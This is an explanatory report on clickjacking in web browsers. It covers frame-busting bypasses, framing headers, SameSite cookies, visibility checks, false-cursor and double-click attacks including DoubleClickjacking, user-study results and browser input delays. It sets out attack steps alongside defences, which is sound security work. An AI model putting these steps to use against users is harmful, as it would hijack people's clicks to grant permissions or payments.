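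The reply is correct about sites that never need to appear in frames, since refusing framing protects them from this attack, but it does not help sites that have to allow framing. The case for blocking the filters also depends on how many legitimate pages use them on frames from other sites, and very few seem to, based on figures posted in the discussion. Firefox's usage data showed such filters on about one page in 18,000 on desktop and one in 2,700 on Android. Another participant regretted not pushing harder for a block when Safari introduced one, which Rebane's report dates to 2017.

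Chromium's developers at first considered the matter the responsibility of websites, but later raised its priority. Their April 2026 announcement, Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026), gave SVG clickjacking as a reason to stop applying SVG filters to frames from other sites, a feature "we perhaps should not have supported". Google's *Chrome 150* (2026) reports that the version released on 30 June 2026 made this change. Firefox still allowed these filters in April, and Mozilla was considering a change.

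Chrome's change removes the filters, but a page can still use the older methods of making another site's frame transparent or covering part of it. Too many legitimate sites depend on these features for browsers to remove them.

### New flaws in 2026

Browser makers continued to find clickjacking flaws in their own products. Mozilla's January 2026 advisory for Firefox 147 lists one that Rebane found in the built-in PDF viewer. Wiz's *CVE-2026-0887* explains that the viewer mishandled instructions sent with a document, which allowed outside style rules to be applied to the viewer. Password managers also let an outsider restyle an interface the user trusts.

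In July, Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 153 (2026) listed a clickjacking flaw in the part of Firefox for Android that runs extensions. Mozilla rated it moderate but did not explain how it worked, so it is unclear whether it resembles Tóth's attack. In August, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-74951 firefox* (2026) listed another clickjacking flaw in Firefox for Android.

Public catalogues give only a rough idea of how common such flaws are. GCVE's *CWE-1021*, a listing for software that does not properly restrict other parties' frames and layers, contains 492 vulnerabilities. Many involve clickjacking or tapjacking, but some do not, such as a Firefox bug that displayed the wrong padlock icon.

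There is no sign that anyone used the January or July flaws against real people. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-0887*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation of the PDF viewer flaw as "none". As of 5 December 2026, OffSeq, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had found no evidence that attackers had exploited the July flaw.

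## Frame restrictions and visibility checks in browsers

Most of the attacks described so far load the target page in a frame, so a site can prevent them by blocking framing. A site whose controls have to work inside other sites' pages can't do this, and needs the browser to check what the user could see when the click arrived. Browsers now support framing restrictions well, but their support for visibility checks is still inconsistent.

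### Frame-busting scripts

Websites first tried to prevent framing with frame-busting scripts, a few lines of JavaScript that run as the page loads. A typical script checks whether the page's own window is the topmost one in the browser. If it isn't, another page has framed this one, and the script sends the topmost window to the page's real address. The genuine site then replaces the hostile page.

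For *Busting Frame Busting*, Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) searched the 500 most popular websites for frame-busting scripts. They found them on 60 percent of the top 10, 37 percent of the top 100 and 14 percent of all 500, and they could bypass every one. These scripts run inside the framed page, so the attacker's outer page can often stop them from running or cancel what they try to do.

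Some attacks cancelled a framed site's attempt to replace the hostile page. Browsers let a page ask visitors to confirm that they want to leave, so an attacker who had framed PayPal could display the question "Do you want to exit PayPal?" just as PayPal's script tried to load its own page instead. A visitor who pressed "Cancel" would stay on the attacker's page. In another version, the outer page repeatedly requested an address that returned no content, which cancelled the pending navigation without any prompt.

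Other attacks disabled the frame-busting script. The sandbox attribute, meant for containing untrusted content, lets a page turn off JavaScript in a frame, and the framed page still receives the user's cookies. Google Chrome also had a filter that disabled code appearing in both a page's address and the page itself, because someone might have injected it. An attacker could copy the frame-busting script into the address to make the filter disable the original.

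Several large sites had flaws in their own frame restrictions. US Bank's script let any domain containing "usbank" frame its pages, including the Norwegian bank husbanken.no. MySpace let Google Images frame its pages, but any site could frame Google Images, so an attacker could frame Google Images and have it frame MySpace. Facebook covered framed profiles with a grey layer 9,999 pixels wide that caught every click. Rydstedt and colleagues made the frame 21,800 pixels wide, which moved Facebook's centred content out from under the layer.

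Desktop browsers could also open sites' mobile versions, which often accepted the same login, but only one site in the survey protected its mobile pages.

Rydstedt and colleagues proposed hiding the page by default and using a script to reveal it only after confirming that no other page has framed it. If an attacker blocks the script, the page stays blank and there is nothing to click. The drawback is that visitors who have turned off JavaScript also get a blank page. The researchers did not claim that the script was secure, and offered it as a stopgap until browsers could enforce framing restrictions themselves.

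### Refusing frames with a header

Browsers enforce the rule through headers, which are short instructions that a server sends along with a page. Microsoft introduced the X-Frame-Options header in Internet Explorer 8. Its value can be DENY, which forbids all framing, or SAMEORIGIN, which allows framing only by the same site. A newer instruction, frame-ancestors, belongs to the Content Security Policy, a broader set of rules about what a page may load and where it may appear. A site that never needs to appear in a frame can send both:

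```
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'
X-Frame-Options: DENY
```

Suppose an attacker's page tries to frame a payment form that comes with these headers. The browser requests the form and reads the headers in the server's reply. Because they forbid framing, the browser shows a message in the frame that the page cannot load, instead of the form. The "Pay" button never appears, so the attacker has nothing to hide or cover. Switching off JavaScript makes no difference, because the browser applies the rule itself.

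Modern browsers generally follow frame-ancestors and ignore the older X-Frame-Options when a page has both, according to *How has use of framing protection security headers changed* (Kopriva, 2026). X-Frame-Options is still useful for old browsers, but frame-ancestors is more flexible because a site can list the addresses allowed to frame it.

X-Frame-Options once had a value, ALLOW-FROM, that let a named site frame a page, but some browsers never supported it and it is now obsolete. *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 survey of the web, found sites that still send it. The survey also found 5,564 attempts to set X-Frame-Options in a page's HTML, where browsers ignore it. The owners of these sites may wrongly believe they are protected.

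The early version of SAMEORIGIN had a subtler gap, because Internet Explorer compared the framed page only with the topmost page. If a site displayed other people's pages in frames, a hostile page in one of those frames could load the genuine site in a frame of its own. The check would pass because the topmost page also belonged to the genuine site. Lekies, Heiderich and colleagues (2012), in *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes*, demonstrated this attack on Google+ and called it Nested Clickjacking. The frame-ancestors rule closes the gap by applying to every page above the framed one.

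Developers can also choose the wrong directive. GCVE's listing for this class of flaw suggests either frame-ancestors or the similarly named frame-src as a mitigation. But frame-src controls which pages a site may put in its own frames, so it does not stop an attacker from framing the site.

### Leaving the framed page logged out

The Twitter worm worked because the browser attached the user's Twitter cookie to a request that came from the attacker's page. A site can now prevent this with SameSite, a setting on each cookie that limits when the browser sends it:

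| Setting | When another site loads the page in a frame | When the user follows a link to the page |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The browser withholds the cookie. | The browser withholds the cookie. |
| Lax | The browser withholds the cookie. | The browser sends the cookie. |
| None | The browser sends the cookie, unless it blocks other sites' cookies generally. | The browser sends the cookie. |

With either of the first two settings, the worm's invisible frame would have contained Twitter's page for logged-out visitors, so the victim's click could not have posted anything from the victim's account. Rydstedt and colleagues noticed the same effect in 2010 with an Internet Explorer feature that disabled scripts in a frame. The feature defeated frame-busting, but it also withheld the user's cookies, which made the attack difficult to carry out.

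The result can also depend on the browser. HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) notes that Safari, Firefox and Brave have restricted or dropped cookies from sites other than the one the user is visiting, while Google decided in 2025 to keep supporting them in Chrome. A framed page might therefore load with the user logged in on Chrome but logged out on Safari.

SameSite protects only actions that depend on a cookie. A wallet such as MetaMask keeps its keys in a browser extension, so withholding cookies would not disable its confirmation screen. Embedded controls such as the Like button need a cookie to identify the person clicking, so their makers have to let the browser send it.

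### The PLANKA dispute

It is debatable whether missing frame headers are a security flaw when a site's cookies already leave framed pages logged out. The question came up in January 2026, when the US National Vulnerability Database published a report on PLANKA, a project and task management tool. *CVE-2025-65922 Detail* states that version 2.0.0 sent neither X-Frame-Options nor frame-ancestors, but also that an attacker could not use this to change anyone's projects. The alleged danger is phishing, in which an attacker frames the genuine application to gain the user's trust, then lays a false form over it to collect a password.

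PLANKA's developers dispute the report. They say their cookies use SameSite=Strict, so the application has no logged-in session when another site frames it. The same-origin policy also prevents a hostile page from reading the frame's contents. They also argue that an attacker could achieve the same result with a fake login page, and that framing the real one "adds no risk" because browsers do not show a framed page's address or padlock.

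In what Kopriva calls overlay phishing, the attacker loads a company's real website in a frame that fills the window and draws a fake login box on top. If the company sends headers that block framing, the victim sees the login box over an error message, which should make most people suspicious. Kopriva describes the attack as common and considers it a good reason for any organisation to send the headers.

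PLANKA's developers have the better argument about clickjacking, since a hijacked click in a logged-out application does nothing on the user's behalf. But they go too far in claiming that framing adds no risk. An attacker could copy the login page, as they say, but framing the original takes less work and gives an exact, up-to-date background. The password box in this attack is fake, so headers that block framing would make the fraud less convincing but would not prevent it. They are still worth sending, since most sites can add one with a single line of server configuration, according to Kopriva.

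### How many sites refuse frames

In June 2026, Kopriva checked the million most popular domains for either header and compared the results with a similar check in 2023:

| Domains checked | With either header, 2023 | With either header, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 27.1% | 23.1% |
| Top 100,000 | 20.6% | 37.4% |
| Top 1 million | 14.4% | 29.7% |

Kopriva suspects that the fall among the top 1,000 occurred because more of those domains now belong to infrastructure that does not serve ordinary web pages, so it probably does not mean that major sites have become careless. Use of frame-ancestors grew fastest, from 1.9 to 7.1 percent of the full million.

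HTTP Archive obtained somewhat higher figures in 2025. It found X-Frame-Options on about 35 percent of sites and a Content Security Policy on 21.9 percent. About half of those policies, or roughly one site in nine overall, included frame-ancestors. In 2010, Rydstedt and colleagues had found X-Frame-Options on only three of 500 sites, and in 2012 Lekies and colleagues reported that about 15 percent of the sites they analysed had some protection against clickjacking. The studies used different samples and counted different things, so they show a general rise but not its exact size.

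These percentages are a poor measure of how many confirmation dialogs an attacker could frame. A server sends the headers page by page, and a news article needs them less than a payment form does. HTTP Archive's survey did not log in to websites, so it did not cover the pages where users approve payments or change account settings. Rydstedt and colleagues found that many sites protected their login or password-reset page but not their front page.

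### Comparing the screen with a clean copy

The second kind of defence allows framing but rejects a click if the control was not fully visible. Adobe added such a check to Flash Player's camera dialog after the webcam attacks of 2008. According to Huang and colleagues, Flash compared the dialog on screen with a stored picture of how it should look. This suited a dialog that always looked the same, but it would not work for most web pages. A payment form shows a different amount each time, a button may change colour under the cursor, and two browsers may draw the same form slightly differently.

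ClearClick, part of the NoScript extension for Firefox, avoided this problem by making a new reference image for each click. When a user clicked inside another site's frame, ClearClick compared an image of the clicked object as it appeared on the page with an image of the same object drawn alone. A transparent frame or a payment form with a patch over the amount would fail the comparison. ClearClick then warned the user and asked them to confirm the click.

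ClearClick ran by default and could not detect which frames contained anything sensitive, so it treated them all as possible targets. Some legitimate sites cover or blend frames for harmless reasons, which caused false positives that each interrupted the user with another confirmation dialog. A related extension, ClickIDS, reduced the number of warnings by requiring the clicked element to overlap with another clickable element, but this requirement also made it miss cropped dialogs and partial covers like those on the payment form.

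InContext, the defence that Huang and colleagues built as a prototype for Internet Explorer 9, applies only to controls that a website has marked as sensitive. When the user clicks one, the browser does the following:

1. It takes a screenshot through the operating system and cuts out the area where the control should be.
2. It draws the control by itself on a blank surface.
3. It compares the two images.
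4. If they match, it delivers the click. If they differ, it cancels the click and notifies the website.

The operating system's screenshot includes other windows, so it can reveal a separate window covering part of the dialog. InContext does not use the simpler method of reading the page's style settings to work out whether anything covers the control, because attackers could put content on top in ways those settings did not reveal, including through Flash. InContext also ignores any zooming or rotation that the outer page applies to the control, and forbids transparency inside the control itself, since a decoy behind it could show through.

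The prototype's screenshot comparison delayed clicks on Facebook's Like button by about 12 milliseconds, on Google's approval dialog by 25, and on PayPal's checkout form, the largest control tested, by just under 31. Taking the screenshot accounted for 61 percent of the delay. Few users would notice such a pause, so speed was not a serious objection to the prototype.

The researchers required websites to opt in for two reasons. Only a site's developers know which of its controls need protection, and a browser that protected everything would disable a whole application whenever something covered one corner of it. Opting in also avoids ClearClick's false positives on sites that never asked for protection. But a dialog has no protection if its developer doesn't know about the feature or forgets to use it.

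Huang and colleagues allowed only a real user action to start the comparison. Otherwise, a hostile page could place a transparent frame over another site's content and use repeated comparisons to work out the pixels underneath.

### From screenshots to layers

The W3C's web security group based its proposal on InContext. Akhawe and colleagues describe an early version in which the browser took two screenshots, one of the protected frame alone and one of what the user saw. Websites could set a tolerance so that a small obstruction would not block a click.

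The new draft, from June 2016, no longer used screenshots, although Kaminsky's co-authors included Huang and Giorgio Maone, who had announced ClearClick in 2008. Computers usually hand the final drawing of the screen to a graphics processor, which receives data quickly but is slow to send it back, so reading the finished pixels would probably take too long. Differences in how long a check took could also leak information about another site's content.

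Under the new draft, the browser moves the protected frame to the front before sending its layers to the graphics processor, to keep other content from covering the control. On the fraudulent food-bank page, the patches over the recipient and amount would be behind the payment form, and the donor would see the fraudster's account and the $400. The frame cannot grow beyond the space the outer page gave it, so an advertisement could not use the feature to take over the screen. If two protected frames overlap, the browser reports the lower one as partly covered.

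A site would request this protection with the input-protection directive. The site could specify which element to protect, how much of it must be visible and how long its appearance must stay unchanged before a click (800 milliseconds by default). The directive's proponents saw it as a possible replacement for X-Frame-Options on older applications because a site could add it without rewriting its pages.

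### Visibility tracking in Chrome

Chrome adopted a narrower version of the idea. IntersectionObserver is a browser feature that detects when an element of a page scrolls into view, and sites often use it to delay loading images until they are needed. A second version added visibility tracking, which lets a framed page check whether the surrounding page has covered or altered it.

web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* explains how this works. The browser reports an element as visible only if it can guarantee that no other page content covers it. The report is negative if the element, or anything containing it, is even slightly transparent or has a filter applied. Most distortions of its shape have the same effect. The filter rule would catch the SVG clickjacking described earlier, even in a browser that still allows those filters on other sites' frames.

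The browser must never report that a hidden element is visible, though it may report that a visible one is hidden. It can therefore use quick calculations with rectangles, which ignore details such as rounded corners. A button at 99 percent opacity counts as hidden, although nobody would notice the difference. This strictness suits a payment button, because the brief delay when a genuine click is rejected matters less than the money a user could lose if a hijacked one is accepted.

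Visibility tracking only gives information to the framed page, whose own code must decide how to respond to a click. In web.dev's example, an advertisement ignores a click unless its button has been fully visible for at least 800 milliseconds. Unlike InContext, the feature offers a guarantee only about other content on the page, not about separate windows.

Stefan Zager, who built the feature for Chrome, announced it in January 2019 on Chromium's blink-dev mailing list as a way to give a strong guarantee that an element is visible. When another developer asked whether it mainly protected advertisers from fraud, Zager replied that it applied to many kinds of UI redressing and that advertising was not its primary use. Zager cited the announcement's first demonstration, which used an embedded payment control.

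Chrome has supported visibility tracking since version 74 in April 2019 and Edge since January 2020, but browser support data stored by Chromium in July 2026 shows that Firefox and Safari still lacked it. The 2019 announcement described Safari's developers as supportive and willing to accept patches. Mozilla had worried that results might differ between browsers, but Zager (2024) reported that Mozilla now supported adding the feature to the standard. The latest published version of that standard, W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023), is a working draft, and MDN's *IntersectionObserver*, a reference for web developers, labels visibility tracking experimental.

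Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* puts use of the feature at about 9 percent of page loads in Chrome. That figure includes pages that use it to measure whether ads could be seen, so it does not show how many confirmation dialogs use it.

Developers also have to decide what to do in browsers that lack this visibility check. In those browsers, web.dev's example treats the element as visible, so a covered button would still accept clicks in Firefox and Safari. That may be reasonable for counting ad clicks, but a payment service would do better to ask for confirmation in a separate window when it can't check visibility.

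### Buttons drawn by the browser

Permission requests allow a different approach, because the browser or operating system controls access to the camera and the user's location. Huang and colleagues discuss earlier research on "access control gadgets", buttons that belong to the operating system but that an app can place in its interface. A genuine click on a camera gadget gives the app access to the camera without a separate prompt, so the system has to make sure that nobody has disguised the gadget.

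Chrome's permission elements follow a similar model, and one for sharing location is now available. The website chooses where to put the button, while Chrome draws it, controls its wording and limits how far the site can restyle it. Chrome also ignores clicks if something covers the button or if the button has just appeared or moved. A website cannot use this method for a "Pay" or "Delete" button, because the browser cannot determine what the button does and so cannot label it accurately.

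### Pop-ups, inserted menus and widgets

Frame headers do not apply to the menus that password managers insert into a hostile page, or to a page that opens in its own window. Google blocked its approval page for sharing account data from loading in frames, but Huang and colleagues opened it in a pop-up window and brought it under the cursor halfway through a double-click. SameSite=Lax cookies would not have prevented this, because the browser sends them when a page opens in its own window. A visibility check alone would also have failed, because the page was visible when the second click landed.

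Widgets that any site may embed are the hardest to protect. The frame-ancestors rule can list permitted sites, but Facebook would have to list much of the web to keep its Like button working. A payment service with a known set of shops could maintain a list, but the list would not protect customers from a dishonest shop on it. These services need visibility checks, which they can currently rely on only in some browsers.

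Even a perfect comparison of the dialog with a clean copy does not protect pointer integrity, because the images browsers produce do not include the cursor. ClearClick tried to compensate by checking whether the page had hidden the cursor over the clicked element. Huang and colleagues found that a fake cursor could still mislead some users even when the real one was visible over the target.

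## False cursors and dialogs that appear just before a click

A fully visible dialog can still receive a click that the user meant for something else. An attacker can mislead the user about where the cursor is, or make the dialog appear under the cursor just before the click.

### Drawing a false cursor

Browsers let pages restyle or hide the cursor, which is useful in games and video players. An attacker can hide the real cursor and draw a fake one elsewhere that moves with the mouse. A simpler version replaces the cursor with an image whose arrow is several pixels away from the actual click point.

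Huang and colleagues built a working version of the webcam example given earlier that targeted Flash Player's camera dialog. As the user moves the mouse, the false cursor drifts away from the hidden real one. By the time the false cursor reaches the "skip this ad" link, the real cursor is over "Allow". The ad is a loud video, which gives the user a reason to hurry.

### Switching the dialog in

In a bait-and-switch attack, the attacker replaces a harmless button with a real dialog just before the user clicks, which requires predicting when the click will come. The attacker can make the switch shortly after the cursor reaches the button, or run a game in which the player clicks one target after another. The second click of a double-click is even easier to predict, because it follows almost immediately and lands in the same spot.

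Jesse Ruderman described the double-click trick in 2002 as a threat to the dialogs that install browser extensions. Huang and colleagues aimed it at the page where Google asks whether another service may have access to a user's account:

1. The attacker's page asks the user to double-click a button.
2. The first click lands on that button.
3. The attacker's page immediately brings up Google's permission page in a pop-up window, with "Allow Access" under the cursor.
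4. The second click lands on "Allow Access", and the attacker can read the user's email.

Google's frame restrictions do not stop this attack, because the permission page opens in its own window. Google can't refuse to open the page from other sites either, because people normally reach it from the service requesting access. A defence has to take into account how long the page has been on the screen, or how the cursor reached the button.

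### The 2012 user study

Huang and colleagues tested their attacks in February 2012 on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They offered 25 cents for a task that lasted about a minute and used harmless replicas of the dialogs. They hosted the task on a site with no apparent link to their institution, so that participants would not trust it more than any other unfamiliar site.

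The researchers recruited 3,521 people and randomly assigned each to one of 27 groups. They excluded 370 who had taken part before and 1,087 in the Facebook groups whose login to Facebook they could not confirm, which left 2,064 people.

Ten groups saw the page with the video advertisement:

| What the participants faced | Clicked "Allow" on the camera dialog |
|---|---|
| A working "skip this ad" link and no attack | 4 of 68 |
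| No link, and an instruction to click "Allow" to skip the ad | 6 of 73 |
| The false cursor | 31 of 72 |
| The false cursor, with the real one also visible | 12 of 72 |
| The false cursor, with a freeze when the real one entered the dialog | 11 of 70 |
| The same, with the freeze starting 10 pixels away | 9 of 72 |
| The same, with the freeze starting 20 pixels away | 3 of 72 |
| The 20-pixel freeze and muted sound | 2 of 70 |
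| The 20-pixel freeze and darkened surroundings | 2 of 71 |
| The 20-pixel freeze, muted sound and darkened surroundings | 3 of 71 |

Few people were willing to share their camera even when instructed to on the page, so the false cursor caused most of the 31 successes. The attack may be more effective than that figure suggests, because many participants did not want to skip the advertisement. In the first group, 26 of the 68 watched all of the charity's one-minute video, and only 35 used the link to skip it. If the same proportion tried to skip it during the attack, the false cursor worked on about 84 percent of them.

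Stopping the page from hiding the real cursor helped only partly. Freezing everything outside the dialog, including the video and the false cursor, worked better. The freeze drew attention to the part of the screen where the real cursor was still moving. It had to begin before the cursor reached the dialog, because a user who had already started to click could not react in time. Muting and darkening made no measurable difference, but so few people were still falling for the attack that the study could not have detected a small one.

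Another four groups faced the double-click attack. It succeeded against 43 of the 90 people who had no protection, and some of the others escaped only because the pop-up was slow to appear. Of the 46 who did not click "Allow Access" within two seconds, 31 had waited more than half a second for the pop-up.

When the window ignored clicks for its first 250 milliseconds, the attack caught 2 of 91 people. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, it caught 1 of 89. For the last group, the window ignored clicks until the cursor had left it and come back, and the attack caught none of 88.

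Huang and colleagues call this last defence pointer re-entry. Its advantage over the delays was not statistically significant, but they preferred it because it imposes no delay on users and an attacker cannot get past it by making the user wait. A page could defeat any ordinary delay by claiming to test the steadiness of someone's hand and asking them to position the mouse, close their eyes and press the button after five seconds.

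### Players who clicked anyway

The other 13 groups played the fast clicking game described earlier, with a $100 prize to keep them engaged. The attack version was designed to identify anonymous visitors. A page could detect when someone pressed its Like button, so the attacker could look up the newest fan on Facebook, read their profile and remove them from the page's list of fans to avoid suspicion. The researchers built this part but did not test it on real people.

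In the attacks, the page swapped in the Like button just before an expected click, and in all but one group it also used a false cursor. The defended groups had a combination of pointer re-entry, a 500-millisecond delay after the button appeared, and the freeze. Some also had an entry delay, which made the button ignore clicks for a set time after the cursor entered it.

| What the players faced | Clicked at all | Clicked on first mouseover |
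|---|---|---|
| Like button as the next target, no clickjacking | 83 of 84 | Not measured |
| Camera dialog as the next target, no clickjacking | 69 of 71 | Not measured |
| Like button switched in before the click | 80 of 84 | 80 |
| The same, with a false cursor | 83 of 84 | 78 |
| Combined defence, no margin around the button | 76 of 77 | 42 |
| Combined defence, 10-pixel margin | 67 of 78 | 27 |
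| Combined defence, 20-pixel margin | 51 of 73 | 12 |
| 20-pixel margin and darkened surroundings | 52 of 73 | 10 |
| 20-pixel margin and 250 ms entry delay | 46 of 77 | 6 |
| 20-pixel margin and 500 ms entry delay | 45 of 73 | 3 |
| 20-pixel margin and 1,000 ms entry delay | 45 of 71 | 1 |
| No margin and 500 ms entry delay | 71 of 77 | 16 |
| 20-pixel margin, 500 ms entry delay and darkened surroundings | 54 of 73 | 6 |

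The first column of results includes the knowing clicks discussed earlier, which made the defences look poor. The researchers therefore relied on the second column, which counts only players who clicked the first time the cursor entered the button.

The first-mouseover count is a reasonable measure of accidental clicks, but it makes the defences look more effective. The researchers did not count players as victims if a defence blocked their first click and they moved away, came back and clicked again. Some of these players had presumably worked out what the button was, but others may have thought the game had missed their first click.

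The two columns show that a display defence can do little about willing clicks. The one-second entry delay reduced first-mouseover clicks to 1 of 71, yet 45 of those 71 players eventually pressed the button, even though the delay had given them time to notice what they were clicking.

The difference was even larger for the camera dialog. Only 6 of 73 people clicked "Allow" when instructed to do so to skip an advertisement, but 69 of 71 clicked it when it was the next target in a game. The dialog was visible in both cases. A browser can guarantee visibility, but it can't undo a habit the user has just learned on the page or remove the lure of a prize.

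These rates may not hold for the general public. The researchers paid participants to "follow the on-screen instructions", which probably made them more compliant than ordinary visitors, and 84 percent of those recruited were under 35. The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates, because the researchers recruited all the groups at the same time and assigned people to them at random.

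### Attacks on perception

Akhawe and colleagues challenged the assumption that people notice a button if it stays in view long enough. In July 2013 they tested five games on 568 people, again through Mechanical Turk. The Like button was fully visible for one to three seconds before the click they were trying to capture, longer than the draft web standard required by default.

| What the game exploited | Participants counted | Clicked the Like button |
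|---|---|---|
| A sudden correction of the mouse | 71 | 99% |
| Attention fixed on another part of the screen | 86 | 55% |
| A habit of clicking when a colour changes | 62 | 53% |
| A tendency to overshoot a moving object | 79 | 29% |
| A practised sequence of movements | 90 | 20% |

The most successful game used a false cursor only briefly. The player moves the mouse towards a link, and just before the cursor arrives, the page hides it and shows a false one veering to the left. The player instinctively corrects to the right, which moves the real cursor onto the Like button, where it reappears. Small moving objects nearby make its return hard to notice, and the player completes the planned click. A browser that checked for a hidden cursor at that moment would not find one, because the real cursor is visible again.

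In another game, an asteroid flashes red at regular intervals and the player scores by clicking it while it is red. After the player has had some practice, the asteroid passes under the Like button and turns red there. Akhawe and colleagues describe the result as a race in the brain between a signal to click and a signal to stop. Training speeds up the first signal, and distractions around the button slow the second.

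The overshooting game relies on the flash-lag illusion, in which people see a moving object slightly ahead of its true position. A mineral shoots out of an exploding asteroid and stops, and the player has to click it before it disappears. The Like button lies just beyond the stopping point, so a player who aims too far ahead will click it instead.

These results are a serious problem for defences based on visibility and delay, although the percentages may be too high. To exclude people who clicked knowingly, Akhawe and colleagues used survey questions from the 2012 study that had already produced unreliable answers. But even the least effective game tricked about one in five of the people counted into clicking a button that passed every proposed visibility test.

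Longer delays might not help. In the game that holds the player's attention elsewhere on the screen, the cursor stays on the Like button throughout, so an entry delay would expire before the click. A game could also get around pointer re-entry by training players to move the cursor out of the button and back in. Touchscreens have no cursor to re-enter a button, and Akhawe and colleagues thought four of their five attacks would work on touchscreens.

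They concluded that only a second confirming click offered strong protection, and recommended putting it in an unpredictable place so that a game could not train people to make it. They acknowledged that this would make every sensitive action take more work. Facebook and Twitter could already have required a second click for every such action but had chosen not to.

### DoubleClickjacking

The double-click attack returned to public attention in December 2024, when Paulos Yibelo, a security engineer at Amazon (Hurley, 2025), published a more reliable version. Hurley also reports that attackers were increasingly using fake human-verification tests to trick people. A request to double-click to prove that you are human would therefore not seem especially strange.

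The 2012 attack had to bring up a new window between the two clicks. Yibelo (2024) instead loads the target page in advance, behind a window that the attacker controls:

1. The attacker's page opens a second window on top of itself, which asks the user to double-click.
2. While the user reads this, the second window sends the original one to a permission page, such as the one for connecting an app to a Salesforce account.
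3. The user presses the mouse button, and the top window closes.
4. The second click lands on the permission page's "Allow" button, which was waiting underneath.

The top window closes as soon as the user presses the mouse button, before they release it. This gains the attack a few milliseconds and, according to Yibelo, makes it work whether the user double-clicks slowly or quickly. The 2012 version failed on many people because the pop-up took too long to appear, and loading the page beforehand removes that delay. Huang and colleagues had predicted that preloading would make their attack more effective.

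Frame restrictions and SameSite=Lax cookies fail for the same reasons they did against the 2012 attack. Yibelo says the attack also gets past SameSite=Strict, which is more surprising because the browser should withhold those cookies when another site sends the window to the target site. The attack may still work on pages that load first and then request the user's data from their own server, since the browser attaches the cookie to that later request.

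Besides the Salesforce and Slack takeovers, Yibelo demonstrated one on Shopify and built versions of the attack that approved transactions in cryptocurrency wallets and switched off a VPN. The claim that the technique affects almost every website goes beyond this evidence. A site is at risk only if one click in a predictable place does something valuable when the user is logged in. Yibelo reports no success rate, so the 2012 figure of 43 in 90 is still the best guide to how many people might fall for it.

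Most of the websites that Yibelo contacted chose to fix the problem, but some did not. Yibelo recommends a short script that disables a page's buttons until the user moves the mouse or presses the Tab key, and says that Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub use something similar. During the attack, the user normally doesn't move the mouse between the two clicks, so the second click lands on a disabled button.

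This is a looser form of pointer re-entry. Any movement over the page enables the buttons, so a slight hand movement between clicks might defeat the protection. The published script also does nothing on devices without a hovering pointer, although Yibelo says attackers could use a double tap on phones. For the longer term, Yibelo suggested a new header that would let sites request browser limits on rapid switching between windows during a double-click.

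### Input delays in Chrome and Firefox

Browsers have their own confirmation dialogs, such as those for using the camera or installing an extension, and a page can often control when they appear. Chrome and Firefox now protect many of these dialogs with an input delay, meaning the dialog ignores clicks for a short period after it appears.

Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles*, a change to the code behind Chrome, explains the need for a delay before a prompt accepts clicks. If the first click of a double-click opens a permission prompt, the second may accept it before the user has had time to read it. The delay usually lasts as long as the system allows for a double-click. Chromium (2011) takes this time from the user's setting on Windows and uses 500 milliseconds elsewhere.

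The same protection covers keyboard input. Text/Plain (2020), a blog about how browsers work, describes a page that prompts visitors to hold down the Enter key and then opens another site, where the held key confirms a transaction. Chrome's protected dialogs ignore repeated input from a held key and clicks that come too close together.

Chromium's guidance for developers recommends a delay of about 500 milliseconds for small dialogs and three seconds for large warnings that fill the page. Where practical, it recommends requiring two clicks in different places instead, much as Akhawe and colleagues did. Many parts of the browser's own interface are still open to clickjacking, according to the guidance.

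These delays protect the browser's dialogs but not a website's permission page, which DoubleClickjacking targets. For controls inside frames, Chromium's *Intent to Implement and Ship* proposed discarding clicks on a frame that had moved at least 10 pixels within the previous 500 milliseconds. This would stop a page from sliding a payment button under the cursor at the last moment. At first, the rule would apply only to frames using Chrome's visibility tracking.

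Firefox has used input delays for longer, and they have proved hard to get right. Mozilla's *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification* addressed a case in which another window could cover a prompt while its delay ran out, then disappear just before a click. A developer explained there that users can't begin to react until they see the prompt, so any delay before that point is wasted. Firefox began restarting the delay whenever its window became active again, but on Linux it acted on the click before it had registered that the window was active, so the first click still went through.

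Attackers could also hide a prompt with the browser's own animations. Mondoo's *CVE-2023-6206* describes a flaw in which the black fade on leaving fullscreen lasted about as long as the delay before permission prompts accept clicks. In Mozilla's discussion of the flaw, a developer said the fade lasted 400 milliseconds and the delay 500. If the delay ran during the fade, the user would have had only about a tenth of a second to react. Tenable's *CVE-2023-6867* describes a similar flaw in which a pop-up took about as long to disappear as the delay lasted.

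NVD's *CVE-2024-2609* reports a later flaw that let the delay expire while the Firefox window was not in focus. Another method used pointer lock, a feature that lets a game capture the mouse, to keep sending clicks elsewhere until the delay had passed. One Mozilla developer did not find this attack very convincing because the prompt was visible the whole time.

By 2025, Mozilla had made the rules stricter. Firefox ignores a click on a prompt in an inactive window, and extends the delay if the page enters fullscreen or locks the pointer. An early click also restarts the delay, so a player clicking rapidly has to stop before the prompt will respond.

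### What delays cost users

Firefox's original delay lasted two seconds and displayed a countdown, and users complained about it for years. In 2004, one user who was installing more than five extensions objected to having to "wait and wait and wait". Another calculated that Firefox's download dialog added three seconds to every file.

An unpopular delay on security dialogs can make users less safe. One participant in a Mozilla discussion observed that most users who found the hidden setting changed it to zero, which removed the protection. A Mozilla developer later called the two-second wait "ridiculous", but thought 500 milliseconds was too short and preferred one second unless there was evidence that users noticed it. Tenable's *6.12 Set Delay for Enabling Security Sensitive Dialog Boxes*, a guide to securing Firefox, gives the default as one second but recommends two.

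The delay is much less annoying if the user never notices it. Mozilla's developers concluded that the button should look normal while it is inactive, because greying it out draws attention to the wait. Someone who has just clicked "start video chat" needs time to move the mouse to the prompt anyway, and by then the button usually works.

Because every early click restarted the delay, someone who kept clicking fast enough could never dismiss the prompt. Test code that Mozilla was using in June 2026 limits the total extension to 20 times the normal delay, or ten seconds for a delay of 500 milliseconds. It also lets developers exempt a button such as "Cancel", since refusing a request by accident does much less harm than granting one.

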